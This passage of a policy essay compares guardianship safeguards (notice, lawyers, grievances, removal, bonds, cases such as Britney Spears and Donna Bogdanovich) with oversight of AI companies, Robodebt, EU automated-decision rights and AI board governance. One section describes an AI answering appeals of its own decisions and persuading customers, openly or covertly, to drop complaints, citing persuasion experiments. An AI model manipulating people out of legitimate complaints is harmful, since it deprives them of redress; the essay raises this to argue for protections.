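OpenAI did not say publicly what information the researchers had mishandled, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Companies have legitimate secrets, and an employee who works with an auditor isn't entitled to hand over everything. Leaking the details of a security flaw could do serious harm, even with good motives. But the researchers fear that the dismissals have discouraged colleagues from speaking openly about safety, and that could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues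 did wrong may decide it's safest to tell an auditor as little as possible.

OpenAI's November protocols have a section on assessors' discussions with employees. The rules for those discussions are better settled there than in a disciplinary hearing. In 2018 Florida's legislature authorised guardians to give confidential information to clerks and state investigators during an investigation. A similar law for AI developers could protect any employee who gives relevant information to an approved auditor through a secure channel. The auditor would have to keep genuine secrets confidential, and the company could still punish an employee who sent the same material to a competitor. A company that thought an employee had told the auditor too much would have to convince an independent official before dismissing them.

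## How can protected people make themselves heard?

An auditor can discover that money is missing from Ruth's account, but would need to hear from Ruth that Karen hasn't visited since spring or that the care home frightens her. Guardianship law gives Ruth several ways to tell a court such things, some of them available before the judge appoints a guardian.

The uniform guardianship act of 2017, on which Washington based its law, offers one of the fullest sets of these rights. The Uniform Law Commission's *The Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act* (2017), a summary by the body that drafted the act, traces it to a 2011 meeting of twenty national organisations. Few states have adopted it. Maine went first, in 2018, and Washington followed. Kansas passed a bill in 2025 that contains some of its rules, and Alaska's legislature was considering a version in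 2026. (Nearly every state has adopted a different uniform act, from 2007, but that one mainly settles which state's court should handle a case.)

### Notice and the hearing

Under the 2017 act, a judge cannot grant Karen's petition unless Ruth has received the papers in person. Within 30 days of the appointment, Ruth must receive a second statement of her rights, written plainly and, if possible, in a language she knows well. The statement lists her rights to object to a move, see Karen's plans and reports, and ask the court to end the guardianship or remove Karen.

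The act's list of rights for this second statement omits the act's own complaint procedure. A Kansas committee noticed the omission and added the procedure, as the Kansas Judicial Council's *Proposed Legislation to enact the Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction* (2024) shows. Even a complete notice may not be enough. Lauren Wille, legal director of the advocacy group Disability Rights Maine, often hears from people who did not realise what they were giving up.

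The hearing lets Ruth speak to the judge directly. The 1997 version of the act let judges excuse her absence for "good cause", which the new act's drafters thought was open to abuse. A judge may now proceed without her only on clear and convincing evidence that she has repeatedly refused to come, knowing the consequences, or that she could not take part even with help. If she can't get to the courthouse, the judge must try to hold the hearing somewhere else or let her join by video. The Kansas committee weakened the rule on refusals slightly, so that one informed refusal would be enough, because it didn't want judges to have to keep scheduling hearings.

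Wisconsin shows how easily a weaker rule fails. *Adult Guardianships in Wisconsin* (Kritzer, Dicks and Abramson, 1993) examined 629 court files from 1989. State law presumed that the person facing guardianship would attend the hearing, and judges were supposed to move it if necessary, yet 98 percent of hearings took place at the courthouse. The person was absent in 61 percent of cases and clearly present in only 22 percent. Judges denied fewer than 1 percent of petitions and limited the guardian's powers in 2 percent of orders.

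Kritzer and colleagues offered two explanations. Judges might have been approving whatever came before them, or families and agencies might have dropped their weak cases before filing. The researchers could not tell from the files which explanation was right, but they thought that in either case judges should see and question the person for themselves.

### A lawyer

The uniform act lets states choose between two rules on appointing lawyers. The first requires the court to appoint a lawyer for anyone facing guardianship who doesn't have one. The second requires this only if the person asks, the visitor recommends it or the judge considers it necessary. The drafters expected that judges under the second rule would still appoint a lawyer in virtually every case.

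Maine chose the second rule, and most people went without. Disability Rights Maine collected data on 2,334 cases filed between 2019 and 2021, according to Disability Scoop's *Adults In Guardianships Often Never Receive Legal Counsel* (2024), and found that 75 percent of the people concerned had no lawyer. Among people with developmental disabilities the figure was 90 percent. (The new law took effect in September 2019, so some of the cases began under the old one.)

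The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *2025-2026 Right to Counsel in Guardianship Cases Overview* (2026) gives the study's results for 2021, which are enough to calculate the share of guardianships that were limited.

| Result in Maine, 2021 | Without a lawyer | With a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Full guardianship | 76% | 56% |
| Limited guardianship | About 3% | About 11% |
| No guardianship | 21% | 33% |

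A Maine probate judge, William Avantaggio, thinks the lawyers probably did not cause this difference. He told The Maine Monitor for its article *In Maine’s probate courts, most adults placed in guardianships don’t have lawyers* that a lawyer is less likely to be involved when someone's need for a guardian is profound and obvious. People who are alert enough to ask for a lawyer generally need less help. This objection is serious because the two groups in the study probably differed from the start, but it does not show that lawyers made no difference. Since Maine law calls for a court visitor whether or not there is a lawyer, we also can't tell from the study whether visitors change outcomes.

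Washington may soon provide better evidence, because researchers could compare similar cases before and after a change in its law. Until June 2026, Ruth had a right to a court-appointed lawyer if she could not pay for one. Under the new law, she has that right only if she objects to the petition, the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel reports. The law took effect on 11 June, according to BillSponsor's *Washington Senate Bill 5837* (2026). But someone who trusts her daughter may not object until a lawyer has told her what she could lose, and by then it may be too late.

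The usual argument for such limits is cost. In 2021 a Maine legislator proposed appointing a lawyer for everyone who did not knowingly refuse one. County officials replied that this would add expense and delay to the many cases where all parties agree, and the bill died. But if the person has no independent advice, a court has little way of knowing whether all parties do agree.

### Should the lawyer argue for what the client wants?

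Suppose Ruth tells her lawyer she wants to go home, but the lawyer thinks she would burn the house down. Lawyers and legislators have long disagreed about what the lawyer should do.

Wisconsin courts usually appointed a guardian ad litem, a lawyer who argues for the person's best interests. The person normally got a lawyer to argue for their wishes only if they asked for one or if the guardian ad litem or judge saw a need. In most of their reports, guardians ad litem said the person should not have to attend the hearing, and only 9 percent of the files showed any sign that anyone had contested the petition.

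The case for this approach is that a client with dementia may ask for something that will kill her, and a lawyer who wins it for her would harm her. Some clients also change their instructions from one hour to the next. But the judge already decides what Ruth needs, with help from a visitor and a clinician. If her lawyer also decides what she needs and agrees with Karen, nobody tests Karen's evidence. In Broward County in 1987, for example, most of the lawyers told the judge that their own clients needed no hearing.

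Under the uniform act, Ruth's lawyer must argue for what she wants or, if nobody can establish that, for the least restrictive result consistent with her interests. This seems the better rule, because a judge can consider an argument only if someone makes it, and can still reject it if it's bad. Kansas adopted the rule in 2025, and Idaho a similar one in 2026.

The lawyer also has to be competent. In *Adult Guardianship and Conservatorship of R* (May 2026), Maine's highest court ruled for the first time that people in these cases have a right to effective counsel. To win on this ground, a person must show that the lawyer's work was unreasonably poor and that it affected the result. R., a man with dementia, complained that his lawyer had not obtained an independent psychological evaluation. She apparently realised only midway through the second day of the hearing that nobody had evaluated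 him.

R. lost because the judges saw nothing to suggest that an evaluation would have helped him. The judges were probably right, since his regular medical providers had given substantial evidence of his limitations. In a closer case, though, a person could find it very hard to prove what a missing evaluation would have shown.

### Visitors, complaints and friends

A court visitor can hear things that Ruth would not say in front of her daughter, Karen. For that reason, the uniform act's section on visitors should require the interview to be private, but it does not. The drafters' comments on the act do warn judges against choosing a visitor who works at Ruth's care home or whom the petitioner has suggested. Kansas kept the visitor's role but made the appointment optional, because the committee doubted that the state could afford a visitor in every case.

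After the appointment, Ruth can file what the act calls a grievance. She need not use legal language or ask for a particular remedy. The judge must consider it, and must hold a hearing if it gives reason to think that Karen should be removed or the guardianship changed. If Ruth repeats the same grievance within six months, the judge may ignore it, provided the court dealt with the first one properly. Under the act, the woman in Colorado whose judge never answered her letter in 1987 would have had a right to this review. Kansas also requires the court clerk to pass every grievance to the presiding judge, so that none is filed away without the judge receiving it.

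The drafters thought mediation between a guardian and a relative could sometimes settle a complaint. They advised against it when the protected person complains, because the guardian has so much more power.

Many complaints will come from Ruth's friends and family, which is one reason to protect her right to see them. Without a court order, Karen can keep a relative or friend away for up to seven days, and a stranger for up to 60. Under the act, judges must also name people who must be told of a move or of a long absence by the guardian. That list would normally include Ruth's adult children, and her husband if he were alive.

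### Britney Spears

A Los Angeles court placed the pop singer Britney Spears under a conservatorship in February 2008, when she was 26. Her father, Jamie Spears, controlled her money for most of the next 13 years and her personal life for much of that time. She kept releasing albums and performing, including a four-year run of shows in Las Vegas.

Britney Spears had most of the channels for making herself heard during her conservatorship. She tried to hire her own lawyer at the start, but the court decided she lacked the capacity to choose one and kept its own appointee, Samuel Ingham. According to sealed records that The New York Times obtained in 2021, Ingham told the court in 2014 that she wanted to explore replacing her father as conservator. In 2016 she told a court investigator that the conservatorship had become an "oppressive and controlling tool" and that she wanted it to end. The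 investigator recommended a path towards independence, but concluded that she still needed the conservatorship because of her complicated finances, her vulnerability to influence and occasional drug problems. She spoke to the judge at a closed hearing in 2019 and later said she did not feel heard.

On 23 June 2021 Britney Spears spoke to the court again, this time in public, for more than 20 minutes by remote link. She told Judge Brenda Penny that the people in charge of her conservatorship had forced her to work, put her on lithium against her will and stopped her from having a contraceptive device removed. She also said she hadn't known she could ask the court to end the conservatorship. These were her allegations, and her father denied mistreating her. If she didn't know she could ask, the court's notice and her lawyer had both failed to make a basic right clear to her.

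Ingham resigned, and on 14 July the judge let Spears choose Mathew Rosengart, a former federal prosecutor. The conservatorship ended on 12 November. Her new lawyer probably helped a great deal, but so did a documentary that February, years of fan protests and her father's request in September to end the arrangement, and nobody can separate their effects. California then changed its law to let people choose their own lawyer and to require that lawyer to argue for what they want.

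Unlike Britney Spears, hardly anyone under guardianship has fans who will stand outside a courthouse. In Virginia, ten people regained their rights between 2015 and 2021, while courts granted more than 4,000 guardianships, according to the Center for American Progress. Most people with advanced dementia will never recover, so the low number does not prove injustice. But Spears needed more than a decade to end her conservatorship even with money, fame and a court-appointed lawyer, and someone with none of these could easily give up.

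### How a guardian can block a complaint

Without breaking any rule that a court is likely to notice, Karen can make it very hard for Ruth to complain. She could choose a care home an hour from Ruth's friends, or let the phone contract lapse to save money. If Karen tells the staff to turn a friend away, they will probably obey, and the friend may not know that a longer ban needs a court order. R. needed help even to send his post, so he could hardly have written to a judge in secret.

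A guardian may also monitor a protected person's private communications. In September 2021, The New York Times reported that a security company working for Jamie Spears had monitored his daughter's phone, including messages to her lawyer. His lawyer said that everything he did was within the authority the court had given him.

Money can be another obstacle. If Ruth asks the court to remove Karen, Karen may hire a lawyer to oppose her and charge the bill to Ruth. The Uniform Law Commission explains that the uniform act limits a guardian's ability to do this. The Center for Public Representation's *Amici Brief of CPR MHLAC DLC CPCS*, filed by disability groups in a Massachusetts case, argues that people under guardianship may hire a lawyer of their choice without first proving that they are capable of choosing one.

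The simplest safeguard would be a way to complain without going through the guardian. Care homes could provide a private phone with a direct line to the court, and someone other than the guardian could visit each year. A monitor should also be suspicious when nobody complains. If none of a professional guardian's 80 clients has ever complained, they may all be content, or they may all be unable to reach a phone.

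### When the AI answers the complaint

A company might use the same AI to refuse an insurance claim and to answer the customer who objects. That would be like the court forwarding Ruth's grievance to Karen and accepting her reply as the ruling. If the AI misread a medical record the first time, it may well misread it again. It also works under the same instructions, so it would not question a policy of refusing too many claims.

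Such an AI might be very good at persuading the customer to drop the matter. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity.

Covert persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) describe an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of a certain economic policy whenever it came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

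Neither experiment tested whether an AI can talk someone out of an appeal, and people may hold on to a claim for money more firmly than to a view on economic policy. Still, the results suggest that a conversation with an AI about the complaint is a greater danger than months of subtle hints from an assistant. They also suggest that a label would be weak protection, since only the open attempt at persuasion worked.

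AI can still help with complaints. It can explain a decision at any hour, in the person's own language, and as many times as they need, which is better than a letter in sixteen-point type. It could also find the relevant rule and draft the appeal on the person's behalf. But the controller should register a complaint before its AI starts to discuss it, and only the person who made the complaint should be able to withdraw it. A human with the power to reverse the decision should then review the complaint. The controller should never reward its staff for reducing the number of complaints people pursue, or train its AI to reduce that number.

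### Rights against automated decisions in Europe

European Union law already provides some of these protections. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may use such decisions only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the decision.

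A company could try to avoid these duties by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. In 2025 the court strengthened the right to reasons, in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data, and that a formula would not be enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, a court or regulator would have to weigh that claim against her right to an explanation.

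The EU's AI Act also gives people notice of high-risk uses and a right to an explanation of the AI's part in decisions that seriously affect them. Anyone may complain to a regulator. But the notice and the explanation depend on the high-risk rules that the Commission has proposed to postpone.

| Channel | For a protected person | For someone affected by an AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Papers in person, then a statement of rights | Notice that a high-risk AI is in use |
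| Reasons | The judge's findings and the guardian's plan | An explanation of the decision |
| A person who listens | The judge and the court visitor | Human review of certain automated decisions |
| Complaint | A grievance to the court | A complaint to a regulator |
| Help from others | Lawyer, family and friends | A non-profit group acting for the person |

Group complaints matter more for AI than for guardianship, because one fault can affect thousands of people in the same way. EU data protection law lets a person ask a non-profit organisation to complain for them. Another EU law lets approved groups sue businesses on behalf of many consumers, but it does not cover a government office that cuts off someone's benefits.

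### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when people have a right to object but must prove the computer wrong. The government's welfare agency ran the scheme from 2015 to 2019 to find people it had overpaid. The central calculation was a single division, so the scheme didn't need AI.

The amount of many benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The tax office knew only what the person had earned in a year, so the system divided that figure by 26. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and then claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she had no income. Her average was:

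A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

The system would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing, and would calculate that she owed money.

She then received a letter telling her to check her income online. Early letters left out the scheme's helpline number. If she did not reply, or could not find payslips several years old, the system used the average and sent her a bill. In the past, officials had often asked employers for the missing records. Under Robodebt the person accused had to find them, and the agency could send about 20,000 letters a week.

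People complained, and some won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an income average could not prove a debt. The agency did not appeal. Because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, other people never learned of the ruling, and the agency kept sending bills. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the agency recalculated it as zero, which left the court with little to decide. That November, the government conceded in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato.

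A class action succeeded where the individual appeals had not. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement and recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, described the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

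Most of the people who received these bills were capable adults with a right of appeal. European rights to notice and human review would not have been enough to protect them if they still had to find the payslips. An agency that says someone owes it money should have to prove the debt, as Judge Romero made Angelique Friend justify her payments to her husband's company. Tribunals should also publish their decisions, and a ruling that a calculation is unlawful should stop the agency from using it on anyone else.

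### Staff who speak up

People affected by an AI can't usually see its instructions, but the controller's staff can. The royal commission heard that Colleen Taylor, who worked on compliance at the Australian agency, wrote to its head in early 2017 to explain why the debts were wrong. The scheme continued for more than two years after she wrote.

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at the largest AI developers if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it.

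The law's protection for employees has limits similar to those of its rules on incident reports. An engineer who discovered that a shopping agent favoured the sellers who paid most would have to rely on more general employment law, because no catastrophe is involved. The law also doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR among the people an employee may tell. The EU's protection is broader in that its general whistleblower law has covered reports of any breach of the AI Act since August 2026. The office that enforces the Act for the most powerful models also accepts anonymous reports online. Still, neither law gives employees much protection if they reveal conduct by a controller that is harmful but legal.

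### What if the person is mistaken, or someone has coached them?

R. believed that a woman he had never met was his girlfriend and had inherited 35 million dollars. He had already sent her money, and he wanted to leave his assisted living facility and drive to her in Michigan, although he had no car or licence. If a court had done what R. asked, he might have lost his own inheritance to her.

The court could listen to R. without having to obey him. He had a lawyer and a two-day hearing, and the judge gave reasons for refusing. The judge also found that R. could communicate what he wanted and that he was unhappy where he lived. His unhappiness matters even if he was wrong about almost everything else, because a guardian might be able to find him somewhere he likes better. Someone who can't remember the year may still be right that nobody has visited since Christmas, and a visitor can check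 whether that is true.

Coaching is harder to detect. A relative who wants Karen's job might persuade Ruth that Karen is stealing, or Karen might persuade Ruth to tell the visitor that all is well. The visitor should therefore see Ruth alone more than once and ask about things that records or other people can confirm. A guardian also needs to be able to limit contact, to keep away a swindler like the one who seems to have found R, but this power is dangerous if the guardian alone decides who the swindlers are.

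Controllers of AI will face many coached complaints, because AI makes them easy to write. Some will be false, and companies that charge a fee for each appeal will encourage weak ones. A controller may reasonably group complaints that make the same point and investigate a sample, but it should not dismiss them because the wording is identical. Hundreds of thousands of Australians had much the same complaint about Robodebt because the agency had made the same mistake in each of their cases.

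## How can a controller be removed, and who takes over?

A complaint does Ruth little good if nobody can remove Karen from the job. Removing Karen could also hurt Ruth if nobody is ready to pay the care home the next day. Guardianship law tries to deal with both problems, but it worked less well for Donna Bogdanovich's clients in California than its written rules suggest.

### Removing Karen, step by step

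Suppose an old friend of Ruth's learns that Karen has stopped paying the care home. The Washington State Legislature's *Removal of guardian for adult* (2020) lets the friend, Ruth, or anyone else interested in Ruth's welfare ask the court to remove Karen. The judge must hold a hearing if the friend's claims, assuming they are true, give good reason to think Ruth may need a different guardian. A letter can be enough to require a hearing, and the judge can also call one without being asked. The California Legislature's *Probate Code section 2651* expressly includes friends and relatives among the people who may ask for a guardian's removal.

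A Washington judge can remove a guardian for failing to perform the job or for "other good cause", so the friend doesn't have to prove theft. California's *Probate Code section 2650* lists more specific grounds, including careless management, a late inventory or accounting, a felony conviction, bankruptcy, and a conflict of interest that creates an unreasonable risk of disloyalty. A California judge can also remove a conservator simply because that would be best for the protected person. Judge Lund could have considered several of these grounds while Angelique Friend was paying her husband's company.

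The hearing may be weeks away, and Karen could empty an account in an afternoon. If waiting could cause loss or injury, the California Legislature's *Probate Code section 2654* lets a judge suspend a conservator's powers before the hearing and order the conservator to hand the estate to a custodian. The Washington State Legislature's *Temporary substitute guardian or conservator* (2023) lets a judge appoint a substitute for up to six months if a removal case is pending, or if Karen is doing the job badly and Ruth needs immediate help. Karen would have no authority during that time. But Washington requires a hearing even for this, so California's rule is better suited to an emergency.

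If the judge then removes Karen for good, the court picks her successor using the same order of priority as before. The successor has 14 days to tell Ruth.

Under California's *Probate Code section 2653*, a judge can order a removed conservator to file an accounting and surrender the estate. If the removal was for misconduct or certain other causes, the court must award costs, including lawyers' fees, to the person who asked for the removal. The conservator must also pay for her own defence rather than charge it to the protected person. But these rules apply when a judge removes a conservator, so one who resigns first may avoid them. Leyla Zabih resigned under a settlement in which the family promised not to report her.

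### Getting the money back

The accounting should show what is missing. The court can then order Karen to repay the loss personally, which is called a surcharge. If she has already spent the money, Ruth's best hope is the bond. The Minnesota Legislature's *Terms and Requirements of Bond* (2025) makes the conservator and the company that sold the bond "jointly and severally liable", unless the bond's terms differ, so Ruth's new conservator could claim the loss from the company instead of from Karen. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Terms and requirements of bonds*, a successor can keep making claims until the full amount of the bond has been paid out.

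A probate court removed Emanuel Gladstone as conservator for his wife, who had dementia, and entered a $317,000 judgment against both him and Ohio Casualty, the insurer that issued his bond, according to Judge Reese's account on appeal. Without the bond, his wife would have had a claim only against him.

A bond also has to be large enough. Utah Courts' *Guardian's and Conservator's Bond* sets the amount at the value of the property the conservator controls without supervision, plus a year's estimated income. Ruth has $240,000 in savings and a pension of $30,000 a year, so her bond would be $270,000. However, Utah's courts often waive the bond. The estate pays for it, so a waiver would save Ruth some money each year but leave her without a bond to cover her losses if the conservator misused her money.

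### Donna Bogdanovich kept control after her arrest

The Professional Fiduciaries Bureau licensed Donna Bogdanovich on 29 September 2011, according to its *Citation Order* (2013). Police arrested her more than 12 years later.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Within months of September 2011 | The Bureau starts to receive complaints |
| 2013 and 2017 | The Bureau issues at least three citations |
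| June 2019 | Her client Vinyasi complains that she has not paid his rent |
| 2022 | A victim goes to the Los Angeles police |
| January 2024 | Police arrest her |
| About May 2024 | The state revokes her licence |
| Autumn 2024 | She gives up control of Vinyasi's money |

The arrest followed a 14-month investigation. The LAPD's *Detectives Seek Additional Victims of Fraud/Grand Theft Suspect* (2024) put the clients' losses at $2.5 million and said she had transferred their money to her own account. She later pleaded no contest, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. According to court records that CalMatters reviewed, the plea covered more than $160,000 from Vinyasi and over $1 million from other clients, a smaller sum than the police had given. Her sentence was four years in jail and four under supervision.

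Soon after the arrest, the Bureau drafted an order for a hearing on 22 January. The order would bar her from any work requiring a fiduciary's licence until the criminal case ended. The court suspended her licence within weeks of the arrest. But, as Piedmont Exedra reported, the suspension did not remove her from any of her appointments. In March a Bureau investigator told the court that, according to the Bureau's records, she was managing 24 open cases and $2.8 million from jail. She remained Vinyasi's fiduciary and controlled his money for nearly ten months after the arrest, until she resigned.

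The gap arose because one body controlled her licence while her appointments depended on other people. Vinyasi's money was in a special needs trust, which pays for things a disabled person's public benefits don't cover, so the rules on removing conservators didn't apply to it. California's trust law lets a court suspend a trustee before a final decision and without a conviction, but somebody has to bring each client's case to the court. Under a better rule, suspending a fiduciary's licence would put a temporary replacement in charge of each of their cases. The Bureau would need an accurate list of those cases, which it did not have for Gregory Oveross.

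Iris Hecker's case shows the same gap after a licence has gone for good. The Bureau had accused her of taking $65,000 in advance fees from a 93-year-old woman with dementia, among other things. Hecker said there was no impropriety but agreed to surrender her licence at the end of 2024, in a settlement that required her to resign from her positions. In March 2026 she signed a document to sell a dead client's San Francisco house for $2.25 million. "I'm not practicing, I'm just finishing," she told CalMatters. (California allows unlicensed people to do such work in very limited circumstances, so the sale may have been lawful.)

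### How long the Bureau takes

In 2025 the Bureau took an average of 58 days to issue a citation, which it uses for faults such as a late annual statement. Cases that ended in the suspension, revocation or surrender of a licence took an average of more than two years from the complaint. If Karen were stealing $5,000 a month, she could take $120,000 in two years. Some of that delay is unavoidable, because the Bureau has to gather evidence and the licensee has a right to a hearing. But the Bureau can act quickly when a criminal court helps it, as the suspensions of Bogdanovich and Oveross show.

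The bureau has shown some signs of activity under its new chief, whom the governor appointed in July 2026. The Professional Fiduciaries Bureau (2026) lists no actions for the first five months of the year and 12 between 16 June and 30 October: Oveross's suspension, three accusations (formal charges) and eight citations, one of them to Zabih. The new chief may have inherited some of these cases nearly finished, and none had ended in a revocation by the end of October.

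### When to suspend before the facts are clear

Bogdanovich's accusers could have been wrong, and a monitor that suspends an honest guardian disrupts the protected person's life for nothing. A judge can weigh the two risks. Let p be the chance that Karen is stealing, H the amount she would take before the full hearing, and D the cost of a temporary substitute, including the upset to Ruth. Suspension is worthwhile when:

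pH > D, or p > D/H

If Karen would take $5,000 a month and the hearing is four months away, H is $20,000. If a substitute costs $3,000, the judge should suspend Karen when the chance that she is stealing is above 15 percent. A court would need much stronger evidence to convict her. The calculation assumes that the substitute is honest and that the suspension stops the theft. In Bogdanovich's case, a suspended licence alone did not stop it.

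The formula also shows why a successor should be ready in advance. A court with a trusted substitute on call has a low D and can act on fairly weak evidence. If a substitute would cost $18,000, the court would have to be 90 percent sure before acting, and by then Karen might have taken most of the money.

### A new guardian, or none

Replacing Karen does not give Ruth any of her rights back, because a new guardian has the same powers under the same order. To get all her rights back, Ruth needs the court to end the guardianship, which lawyers call restoration of rights.

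Wood and Pogach (2018), in *Guardianship Termination and Restoration of Rights*, give three grounds for ending a guardianship. The person may have recovered, may now have enough help from others to decide for herself, or may never have met the legal test. In Washington, Ruth would only have to present evidence that would justify ending the guardianship if nobody disputed it. The judge must then end it unless someone proves that she still needs a guardian, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Termination or modification of guardianship for adult*. When Wood and Pogach wrote, only two states put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to keep the guardianship in this way, and eight made the person prove her case by clear and convincing evidence.

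The main research on restoring rights to people under guardianship is a 2017 study by the American Bar Association and Virginia Tech, which found 275 cases over three years in Minnesota, Washington, Illinois and Kentucky. The National Council on Disability's *Beyond Guardianship* describes the typical person in these cases as about 40, with a mental illness, less than $50,000 and a relative as guardian, who regained all rights after two to five years. The guardian had filed the petition in 40 percent of cases, and the person under guardianship had filed it in almost as many. Hardly anyone contested the petitions.

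Few of the people who regained their rights were like Ruth. Only about a fifth were 60 or older, and dementia was the stated reason for the guardianship in fewer than 5 percent of cases (Whitlatch and Diller 2022). That is partly because dementia usually gets worse, but courts and lawyers may also expect too little of older people. Whitlatch and Diller describe several older people who did regain their rights. One was a 67-year-old New York man who had agreed to a guardianship after he broke his neck and faced eviction. He recovered within about a year. His guardian fought his attempt to end the guardianship, but he won after a hearing.

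The success rate of petitions can't be calculated from the 275 cases, because the researchers collected only successful ones. North Carolina supplied the results of 223 cases from 2010 to 2015, and about three-quarters had succeeded, so a petition that reaches a decision may have a good chance there. The guardian's attitude also seems to matter. Elsewhere in the study, 50 percent of petitions succeeded when the guardian supported them and 33 percent when the guardian was opposed, although guardians may simply oppose the weaker petitions.

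The larger problem is that few people under guardianship try to have their rights restored. Many don't know they can. Some write to the court and get no reply, and others ask the guardian for help and are refused. Pollock and Rusciano (2020) point out in *Right to Counsel in Restoration of Rights Cases* that a person may need medical evidence but have no right to order a medical examination. They count 27 states that require courts to appoint a lawyer in these cases. Wood and Pogach count 12, probably because Pollock and Rusciano include states whose laws only say that restoration must follow the same procedures as the original guardianship case. Even a court-appointed lawyer might not argue for what the client wants.

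Cost also deters people from trying to end a guardianship. A Colorado court let a guardian charge the protected person for the guardian's expenses in opposing restoration of that person's rights. The state's legislature then forbade guardians to oppose or interfere with a petition by the person under guardianship. That goes a little too far, because an honest guardian may know about a swindler who is waiting for the guardianship to end. It would be better to let the guardian give evidence but have someone else decide whether to pay for opposing the petition.

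Entering a guardianship can also be much easier than leaving one. Whitlatch and Diller describe a woman in Washington, D.C., whom they call Dolores, who agreed to have a guardian and later changed her mind. She could not withdraw her consent, and had to prove she was no longer incapacitated. Anyone who gives an AI agent access to their accounts should be able to cancel it without giving a reason.

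### Boards, and five days at OpenAI

The difference between replacing a guardian and ending a guardianship also applies to AI. If Medicare replaced one of the companies in its WISeR trial with another on the same terms, Ruth would have a new controller with the same reason to find her care unsuitable. She would have no controller if Medicare went back to judging claims without AI.

A company's board can usually dismiss its chief executive. OpenAI's board tried this on 17 November 2023, when a non-profit controlled the company and the directors owed their duty to the non-profit's mission, not to investors. The board removed Sam Altman, said he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave the public almost no details.

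Altman's removal lasted five days. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but had no seat on the board, offered him a job. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him. Many also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis put at risk. The board named one interim chief executive and replaced her with another within days. Altman then returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. A law firm's review later found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

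The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. D in the formula was very large, because the company might have lost nearly all its staff. The board had no lasting successor ready and had not explained itself to the people whose support it needed. The directors may have been wrong about Altman, and the staff may have corrected their mistake. But the staff and Microsoft were judging what was good for OpenAI, and partly what was good for themselves. They would have had the same power to reverse the decision if the directors had been right.

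### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Shareholders can often vote out a board, but some AI companies limit that power. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and Fortune reported how the company divides control:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Its trustees may not hold Anthropic stock directly.
- The seven co-founders have a company that holds a single special share. That share has 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.
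- The founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days.

On any matter that the founders' share decides, all other shareholders together could cast only 49.9 percent of the votes. Five of the seven founders would have to leave before their control ended. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but they would still keep the vote after doing so.

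The trust is the more promising check. It could elect directors willing to dismiss the chief executive. Its trustees would have no shares of their own to worry about, unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, but Anthropic's employees could still threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended, so the trust's independence depends on who has to agree to an amendment.

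Neither company's arrangement gives a vote to the people its AI affects. Ruth can ask a judge to remove Karen, and the judge has to hold a hearing if her reasons are good enough. A user of Claude or ChatGPT has no similar right to challenge the company's leadership.

### Regulators, courts and users who leave

Regulators have some power over AI systems but little over the people who run them. California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek fines. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Such an order resembles ending a guardianship more than replacing a guardian. It would stop the harm, but the law doesn't provide anyone to take over the model's work.

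American bank regulators have a fuller set of powers. They can remove a bank's officers, and when a bank fails they can transfer its accounts to another bank, often over a weekend. Large banks must also file plans for how their own failure would be handled. A court can appoint a receiver, someone who runs a company in place of its managers. An AI regulator could ask a court to appoint one, but the receiver would need to understand the AI system and keep the company's engineers from leaving.

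Users can end a controller's power over them by leaving. Leaving a shopping agent such as Muse is quick and needs nobody's permission. It works less well after a year, when the agent has a record of the user's sizes, allergies and unpaid bills that a rival lacks. A right to transfer this history to another company would help. Leaving also protects only the person who leaves, and Ruth can't leave a company that reviews her claims for Medicare.

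### Who holds the model, the records and the passwords?

When Karen is removed as guardian, someone still has to pay Ruth's care home that day. A company or public office that depends on an AI has the same problem on a larger scale when the AI's controller is removed, and some of what the new controller needs has no close parallel in a guardianship.

| What the successor needs | Ruth's new guardian | A new controller of an AI |
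|---|---|---|
| Authority | A court order that the bank will accept | A court order or contract that staff and suppliers will accept |
| Means to do the job | Ruth's money | The model, its instructions, computers and money to run them |
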